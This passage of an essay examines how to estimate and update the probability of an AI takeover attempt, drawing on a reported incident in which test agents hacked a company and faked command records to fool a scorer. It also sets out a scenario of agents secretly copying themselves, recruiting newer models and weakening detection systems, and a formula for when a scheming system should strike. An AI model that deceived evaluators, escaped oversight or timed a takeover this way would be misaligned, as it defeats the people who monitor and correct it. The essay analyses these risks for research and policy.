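That may be too reassuring, because investigators can miss things. They spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, however, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. One reader commented on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* that the terms of access were "extremely restrictive". If the investigators would have missed half of any signs of worse motives, a clean record becomes 65% likely under H and 95% likely otherwise. The combined ratio is then about 2, and the estimate rises from 5% to about 10%. One agent also wondered whether anyone was logging its thoughts, so the agents may have left their reasoning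 unaltered because they didn't expect anyone to read it.

The boundary between the two hypotheses is also less clear than it looks in the table. A commenter on Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) proposed that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do it. This may well be right, but it is also how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. A system that would attack a company to learn about a scorer might also take control of the company to be sure of its score. If it would, then even though its only goal is to pass, it belongs under H.

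Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was more alarmed than that commenter. She wrote that agents often helped their "peers" even when this didn't advance their own task, which is evidence against each agent caring only about its own score. The training for collaboration could explain this help without any interest in power. But compared with the known cases of test cheating from six months earlier, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

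The 50% figure is a judgment about how far behaviour has moved, not a probability of takeover. Cotra worries that after another jump of the same size, agents could be motivated to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. She expected leading systems to be capable of this within about six months. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, until they controlled the company's AI development. If she is right about the trend, the attack is better evidence about the next generation of systems than about the agents that carried it out.

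More facts would make the ratio easier to judge. METR wants outside researchers to be able to establish whether agents in such incidents actively deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Evidence that they would have done something much worse would raise the ratio. METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If so, the attack was likely whether or not H is true, and the ratio falls towards 1.

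### What silence is worth

Nobody has reported an AI system trying to take control from humans. If capable schemers would wait until they could win, the lack of reports is only weak evidence against H. Suppose the chance of seeing no attempt so far was 90% if H is true and 100% if it is false. An estimate of 5% would then fall only to about 4.5%.

With p as the prior and s as the chance of silence if H is true, the rule is:

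P(H | silence) = p × s ÷ (p × s + 1 − p)

| Chance of silence if H is true | Prior of 0.5% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45% | 4.5% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 2.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4% |

So the weight of the silence depends on how likely it is that willing systems would already have tried and failed. Consider a system that has a chance a of succeeding now and a chance b of succeeding later, and let q be the chance that it will still be able to act later. If success is all it cares about, it should try now only when:

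a > q × b

If a system's chance of success is 1% now and 50% later, it should wait unless q is below 2%. That is a strong reason to wait, especially for a system that expects its successors to share and pursue its goals. But a system might put q close to zero if it expects its developers to retrain or replace it next week, or if it cares only about its current task and not about what happens afterward.

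In an online discussion, one person thought the most plausible early attempt would come from an AGI willing to gamble, perhaps because it had little to gain by waiting. It would try to escape and conquer the world despite knowing it had only a 1% chance of success, get part of the way, and fail. The person gave about a 5% chance to something like this happening. For someone who accepts that figure and thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems would be willing to try at all, the chance of such a failure is 10% if they are willing. This leaves a 90% chance of seeing no such attempt even if they are willing, as in the top row of the table.

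How far the absence of takeover attempts should move the estimate also depends on the number of different systems. If ten unrelated systems each had a 5% chance of trying too early, there would be a 60% chance that none did. With fifty such systems, the chance would be only 8%. Real systems are less independent than that, but the absence of attempts will still become stronger evidence as more developers build systems that could make a serious attempt.

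If some systems would attempt a takeover early, we should see clumsy attempts with poor odds before any that could succeed, so several years without any attempt should be reassuring. If schemers wait, the first recognisable attempt may be one they expect to win, and we would learn little from years of good behaviour beforehand. A failed attempt with poor odds would be strong evidence for H, and it would also show that not every willing system waits.

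Assuming that schemers are patient also changes how the Hugging Face attack should move the estimate. Agents waiting for a chance to take over would have good reason not to attack a well-known company over a test, since doing so was likely to make their developers more careful. If patient schemers had only a 10% chance of producing such an incident, compared with 20% if H is false, the ratio is 0.5 and an estimate of 5% falls to 2.6%. Someone who dismisses silence as evidence because schemers are patient therefore can't easily treat a noisy attack as strong evidence of scheming. They can hold both views if they expect some systems to be patient and others reckless, but then the silence should lower their estimate a little.

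Cotra gives a further reason to put less weight on an absence of new warnings. She isn't sure there will be another warning this clear, because later groups of agents could hide their activity better and AI companies could play down what they find.

### Which events would change people's minds?

Forecasters can also say in advance how much an event would change their estimate, which makes it harder to adjust the ratio afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues designed their conditional trees study for this purpose, interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, so the answers concern extinction, the last step in the chain, rather than a takeover attempt.

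Each person named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would greatly change their estimate, usually upwards. Anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions could win $1,000. The team turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, though it never finished writing a few of them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the team then chose a shortlist of questions to forecast for about twenty minutes each. Eleven experts, nearly all of whom put the probability of extinction at 5% or higher, answered randomly selected questions from the shortlist.

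The team ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. An event that would transform someone's estimate but almost certainly won't happen scores low, and so does a likely event that would barely matter. If the answer moves an estimate from p to r, the gain is:

r × ln(r/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the gain if the event happens and the gain if it doesn't, each multiplied by its probability. The team then divided this by the most that anyone starting at p could learn, which is the value of finding out for certain whether extinction will happen:

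−p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

One superforecaster's answers show how it works. The event was AI systems locking large numbers of people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, or certain housing and jobs by 2030. This person gave extinction 0.1% and the event 0.5%, but would raise the estimate of extinction to 10% if the event happened. If it didn't, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05%. The gains are 0.367 and 0.00015, so the value of information is:

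0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020

The maximum score for someone whose estimate is 0.1% is 0.0079, so answering the question would remove about 25% of their uncertainty. The question scores this high, even though the event is unlikely, because half of that 0.1% comes from worlds in which the event happens.

The same event came first among the 2030 questions for both groups. But one superforecaster raised that group's average from about 0.5% to 3.6%. In the one-minute round, the same person's answers had given the question a score of only 1.8%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the team found no significant difference between any two questions on the shortlist.

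The table gives each group's average probability for six of the events, and the average factor by which each event would multiply the group's estimate of extinction risk.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics | 16%, × 13 | 37%, × 1.9 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33%, × 2.5 | 17%, × 1.2 |
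| By 2030, a panel says that extinction-level pathogens will be possible and fairly cheap | 39%, × 1.9 | 25%, × 0.8 |
| By 2030, an inquiry or a leading AI lab reports deception by one of the lab's systems | 32%, × 3.2 | 66%, × 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers try to shut down a costly system for seeking power | 38%, × 2.4 | 54%, × 1.4 |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 6%, × 23 | No answers |

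The deception event has very probably happened. It required only that a leading lab's system do something unintended and that the resulting inquiry report that the system may have deceived its developers or deployers. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack found that agents had faked records of the commands they ran. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, which a strict judge might not count as deceiving developers or deployers, but the scorer belonged to the people testing them.

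At least half of the power-seeking event has happened, because the agents hacked a company and the models almost certainly cost enough to qualify. Someone would still have to decide whether containing the agents counts as trying to disable or destroy the system. Nothing on the scale of the lockout or the million deaths has happened, and the revenue question can't resolve "yes" before 2030.

If both groups updated as they said they would, the deception event alone would roughly triple the superforecasters' average estimate, from 0.25% to about 0.8%, and raise the experts' from 17% to about 18%, leaving the groups far apart. The team suggested asking participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they do.

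### Puzzling answers about warning shots

A forum reader was surprised that the experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if the lockout happened than if it didn't. Such an event would show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments and companies into acting, which could lower the overall risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, so readers shouldn't give any one number much weight. It added that these experts may have expected a lockout to provoke little response, or to be especially hard to recover from. In the adversarial collaboration, which included many of the same people, the concerned group answered more carefully and estimated a lower risk if a series of deadly AI disasters occurred.

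Both answers can be reasonable, because a conditional forecast combines what an event reveals with what it causes. Suppose a warning shot reveals enough danger to double someone's estimate from 15% to 30%, but the response to it then cuts the risk by two-thirds. Their estimate should end up at 10%, even though they are now more worried about the AI systems themselves. A disaster could therefore both raise the probability of H and lower the probability of a successful takeover.

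Oddly, the superforecasters lowered their estimate of the probability of extinction by a fifth, on average, when supposing that no aligned AGI would exist by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters took this to mean there would probably be no AGI at all.

### Counting evidence twice

The Hugging Face attack produced a report by OpenAI, a report by outside investigators and a great deal of news coverage. Someone who starts at 5% and applies a ratio of 3 once, for the attack itself, arrives at 14%. Applying that ratio to each of the three accounts counts the same attack three times, which multiplies the odds by 27 and gives 59%. Treating each agent as separate evidence can inflate the estimate even more. Even a ratio of 1.01 for each of 700 agents multiplies the odds by more than 1,000, taking 5% to about 98%.

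Separate incidents can also provide overlapping evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, AISI's smaller incident later in July was less surprising, because people already knew that agents in hacking tests might break out and cooperate. The ratio for the second incident should therefore take the first into account. If, for example, the second was then 80% likely under H and 60% likely otherwise, its ratio is 1.33. With a ratio of 3 for the first incident, the two together multiply the odds by 4 and raise a 5% estimate to 17%. Using a ratio of 3 for both would raise it to 32%.

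The forecasting questions have the same problem, because a single attack could count towards both the deception event and the power-seeking event. Seven of the superforecasters later considered four events together: the lockout, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking shutdown. If all four happened, the forecasters' average estimate of extinction risk would rise by a factor of 10.7, from 0.94% to about 10%. Multiplying the four separate factors would give a factor of more than 1,000, which is impossible for an estimate that starts near 1%. Outliers inflate some of the separate factors, but the four events would also provide much of the same evidence.

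A prior can also already reflect the new evidence. The LEAP panel made its forecasts in May and June 2026, before the attack, so they can't account for it. Paul Christiano made his estimates in September, after the attack, so raising them because of it would probably count it twice.

### Updating on what one already expected

An event that someone confidently expected can't raise their estimate much. Since P(E | H) can't exceed 1, Bayes' rule sets a limit:

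P(H | E) ≤ P(H) ÷ P(E)

Someone who gave H a 5% probability, and thought there was an 80% chance of a large case of unsanctioned coordination by now, can raise their estimate of H to at most 6.25% when such a case happens. This helps explain why the experts said that a deceptive AI system would barely change their estimates, since they had already given it a 66% chance.

The limit applies to the event as the person described it beforehand. Cotra knew from OpenAI's first announcement that several models had been involved, but she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had started several helpers, and that they were after the answer keys. Someone who expected that kind of escape can still learn from the scale of the cooperation and the agents' interest in the scorer. One of her commenters wrote that the incident hadn't surprised him and that he wanted to know why not.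 If he had expected hundreds of agents to cooperate, he had little to update on, but people easily overestimate afterwards how much they had expected.

An estimate that would rise after an incident also has to fall if the incident doesn't happen. Using the figures at the start of this section, the person whose estimate was 5% gave the attack a 22% chance beforehand. If the summer had passed without an attack, their estimate should have dropped to about 2.6%. Someone who wouldn't have lowered their estimate in that case has no grounds for raising it after the attack.

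## Can such numbers guide decisions?

A government that restricts AI development because of a probability should be able to explain that probability to the people it restricts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can do this for existential risk from AI. They think a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, and that attaching a number to the belief makes it look better founded than it is. They don't object to forecasting the risk as research, or to companies using the forecasts privately.

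They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is a base rate, but they say that we can't use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another is to deduce a probability from a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rate of large ones, and use physics to estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics.

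That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasters' written reasons were mostly ordinary speculation. Paul Christiano says much the same about his own numbers.

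They also argue that a good track record can't make up for the lack of a method, since errors in very small probabilities barely affect a forecaster's score. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two forecasters answer different questions, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under the squared penalty. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough, and only about 1,000 of those have a true probability below 1%. So the error can be detected in principle, but nobody has 1,000 resolved questions that resemble an AI takeover.

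Harford objects that the usual way to hold forecasters to account, "set a deadline and wait", doesn't work for human extinction. It could work for a takeover attempt, since people would survive a failed one and could score the forecasts. But the score for a 2050 forecast would come long after the decisions the forecast was meant to inform.

He adds that even an accurate number may not help. Planners at a mainframe computer company once forecast the world's demand for computing power, but never seriously asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the exact probability of a takeover attempt still wouldn't know whether to watch for copies of one model inside a single company or for systems from several developers.

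### The number behind a refusal

A government that refuses to state a probability may still act on one. Suppose a safety rule has a cost of c and would cut the probability of catastrophe, p, by a fraction f. If the catastrophe would cost L, the rule is worthwhile when:

p × f × L > c

If the rule costs a thousandth of what the catastrophe would, and cuts the risk by a tenth, it is worthwhile whenever p, the probability of the catastrophe, is above 1%. A government that weighs costs and benefits and rejects this rule is acting as if p were below 1%, or as if the rule wouldn't work.

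Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly because they expect restrictions to increase existential risk. But that expectation is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways", so policies should also do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable rule for a democracy but doesn't reduce the risk.

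Stating numbers also exposes disagreement. Two advisers may both call a takeover attempt "unlikely" when one means 20% and the other means one in a million.

People can interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

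Another reader pointed out that a decision depends on how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability doesn't show. If astronomers were certain to find and divert every dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but this would be a bad reason to cancel the programme that diverts them. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe already allow for the safety work that the forecaster expects. A government considering a policy therefore needs two estimates of the risk, one with the policy and one without it.

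### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking experts for more than a probability. It distinguishes randomness from ignorance. For example, if you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side in six has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If the sides you have seen are typical, the probability is 1/3.

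An expert divides 100% among evidence for a claim, evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the share for the claim, and Plausibility is Belief plus the share for ignorance.

Suppose two experts do this for a coordinated takeover attempt by 2050. The first gives 10% in favour because of incidents like the Hugging Face attack, 20% against because those agents seemed to want only to pass a test, and 70% to ignorance about future systems. The second reads the same reports and gives 5%, 60% and 35%. Lohn describes three ways to combine such answers, two of which begin by multiplying them. The combined evidence for an attempt comes from cases where both experts support the claim, or one supports it and the other doesn't know:

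(0.10 × 0.05) + (0.10 × 0.35) + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.075

The experts contradict each other in the cases where one is for and the other against:

(0.10 × 0.60) + (0.20 × 0.05) = 0.07

Yager's rule adds this 7% of conflict to ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other shares by 0.93 so they add up to 100%. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. For two equally weighted experts, this means multiplying their answers in each category, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

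| | For (Belief) | Against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| Second expert | 5% | 60% | 35% | 40% |
| Yager's rule | 7.5% | 61% | 31.5% | 39% |
| Dempster's rule | 8.1% | 65.6% | 26.3% | 34.4% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 7.8% | 38.0% | 54.3% | 62.0% |

The combined Belief is about 8% whichever method we use, but Plausibility ranges from 34% to 62%. Logarithmic pooling fits this case best because both experts read the same reports. A government that would act on a 20% risk still can't tell whether to act, because the Belief is below 20% and the Plausibility is above it. Plausibility is also high for any claim that nobody has investigated, so a high Plausibility can't justify an expensive policy on its own.

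These measures are more useful for diagnosing disagreement. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration could, mathematically, have had the same Belief in catastrophe. He gets a probability by dividing the evidence for a claim by the total evidence for and against it. If both groups had 0.05% in favour, but the sceptics had 49.95% against and the concerned group only 0.15%, their probabilities would be 0.1% and 25%. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is that we're safe. Nobody asked the participants for these figures, so we don't know whether this is the real explanation. The conversion can also give absurd results, such as a probability of 100% for an expert with 15% in favour, nothing against and 85% ignorance.

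Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce paradoxes too. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a well-known one for Dempster's rule. In a version adapted to AI, one expert is 99% sure that the next major AI disaster will come from a system acting alone, and another is 99% sure that it will come from human misuse. Each gives the remaining 1% to a coordinated takeover attempt. Dempster's rule assigns the takeover attempt 100%, because it is the only possibility both experts allow. Yager's rule assigns it 0.01% and the rest to ignorance.

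Lohn also names several other tools without working them through:

- A probability box puts upper and lower limits on a forecast, such as a 2% to 30% chance of an attempt by 2035 and 5% to 60% by 2050.
- Possibility theory scores how far our knowledge allows an outcome, so "an attempt by 2050" and "no attempt by 2050" can both get the highest score.
- Fuzzy sets allow partial membership of a vague category. For example, an analyst might count the Hugging Face attack as 0.2 of a coordinated takeover attempt.

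Someone still has to choose all these numbers, and Lohn accepts that experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. He mainly aims to communicate uncertainty better, not to make forecasts more accurate.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Decision-makers can also ask how high the probability of catastrophe would have to be to change their decision. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest acceptable risk the "Faust parameter", according to an online discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*.

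Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate it for a benevolent planner who cares about how much people consume, now and in the future. In their main example, the economy grows by 1.75% a year if humans stay in charge and by 30% if AI takes over the important decisions. They call this an AI takeover even if people hand over control willingly, so it needn't involve an attempt. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies immediately. With W₀ as total welfare under human control and W₁ as total welfare under a well-aligned AI, the highest acceptable probability of misalignment is:

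p = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The other main assumption is how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which depends on a number θ. The welfare from consuming an amount C is:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption, C, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, however much consumption grows. Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic, based on studies of how people make choices, which gives a maximum acceptable risk of 0.28%. The maximum is 45% when θ is 1 and about 0.001% when θ is 2.

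The low figures depend heavily on an assumption about how good life already is. The formula gives zero welfare, the same as being dead, when consumption (C) is 1. The published results match the formula if today's consumption is about 47,000, which looks like an amount in dollars per year. With θ at 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so even enormous wealth could add almost nothing.

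Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts instead from the values that US policymakers place on saving lives. They imply that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Growiec and Prettner's assumptions make it worth about 430 times a year's consumption when θ is 1.5. Using Jones's figure in their model greatly changes the answers:

| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With Jones's value of life |
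|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that a planner should accept almost no risk depends on θ, how they value life today, and the discount rate. With θ at 1.5, their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because discounting at 3% a year shrinks the value of everything after that to about 0.28%.

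Jones's own model has an annual risk of extinction, δ, for as long as society uses advanced AI. If a year of life is worth v years of consumption and AI raises growth to a rate of g, using it is worthwhile while:

δ × v < g

With growth of 10% a year and v at 6, the cutoff is a risk of about 1.7% a year. If the risk is 2%, society should stop immediately. If the risk is 1% and θ is 1, society should continue for 40 years, at a one-in-three chance of extinction, for a 55-fold rise in consumption. It should then stop, because v rises as people get richer, which lowers the cutoff. If θ is 2 instead, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

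### Which decisions change with the estimate?

Growiec and Prettner's limits apply only once AI is in charge, so we can't compare them directly with an overall p(doom). Their overall figure is the chance that transformative AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it takes over and the chance that it is misaligned, either from the start or later.

To illustrate how Elon Musk might reach his estimate of 10–20%, Growiec and Prettner assume a 100% chance of arrival, an 80% chance of takeover, and a 19% chance of misalignment, which gives 15%. For the superforecasters' 0.38%, they keep the 19% but assume only a 20% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of takeover. Neither Musk nor the superforecasters gave these inputs. The two totals differ by a factor of 40, yet someone with either view should make the same decision about putting AI in charge, because the danger would be the same once AI was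 in charge.

Decisions about safety spending need a different calculation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, equivalent to spending about 5% of GDP a year for twenty years. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

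By the same reasoning, a 1% risk justifies spending about 0.5% of GDP a year on a safety programme that would remove only a tenth of the risk. The table applies this reasoning to two sizes of programme and compares three of the risk limits above for putting AI in charge. The risk is the chance of everyone dying from AI within twenty years for the spending decisions, and the chance that an AI in charge is misaligned and kills everyone for the decisions about putting AI in charge.

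| Decision | 0.1% risk | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 0.01% of GDP a year to remove a tenth of the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spend 1% of GDP a year to remove a tenth of the risk | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put AI in charge, if the limit is 0.28% | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Put AI in charge, if the limit is 16% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Put AI in charge, if the limit is 45% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

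The cheap programme is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.02%, as it is in most published estimates. The expensive one is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2% or the programme removes more than a tenth of it. In his fuller model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even without counting the welfare of future generations.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a kind of Pascal's wager, in which the value of all possible future people makes even a tiny risk of extinction outweigh everything else. The case for more spending doesn't need that argument. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes in general, while arguments based on future generations could demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

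The probability of a coordinated attempt hardly matters for some precautions against it. Checking the messages that AI agents send one another could help catch another Hugging Face attack even if no AI system ever tries to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of policy. Halting AI development is much harder to justify without an estimate, because its drawbacks are large and certain.

### Whose numbers do decision-makers hear?

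Even a government that knows its risk limit can get a biased estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that this belief can easily lead them to think it might end the world too. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about existential risk. They add that people in the AI safety community can show commitment to the cause by giving a high p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor focus on reasons for overestimation because the people calling for restrictions cite high numbers. But estimates can also be biased downward, since companies that profit from AI have reason to play down its dangers.

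They also suspect that some scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so people who are unsure may choose the high end of their range. But a higher figure isn't necessarily a mistake, because the arithmetic mean of several competing estimates can be well above the middle one.

Publicity also affects which estimates people hear, since a researcher who says 0.1% is less likely to make the news than one who says 10%. Harford notes that people often make predictions to get attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% drew attention, although AI insiders had said similar things for years.

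The choice of experts could greatly change the estimate a minister hears. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. If the other 49% averaged 2%, the more worried group must have averaged about 34%. A minister who met only that group would hear an average estimate more than three times the survey's median. One remedy is to choose a panel before anyone knows its members' answers, and to publish every member's estimate and reasons.

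Decision-makers should also ask how much risk the person giving an estimate will accept. Growiec and Prettner suggest that political leaders and the heads of AI companies may be unusually tolerant of existential risk, or may feel that competition forces them to take it. An executive who would accept a 45% risk could sincerely estimate it at 20% and keep building, while a member of the public who agreed with that estimate but would accept only 16% would want the company to stop.
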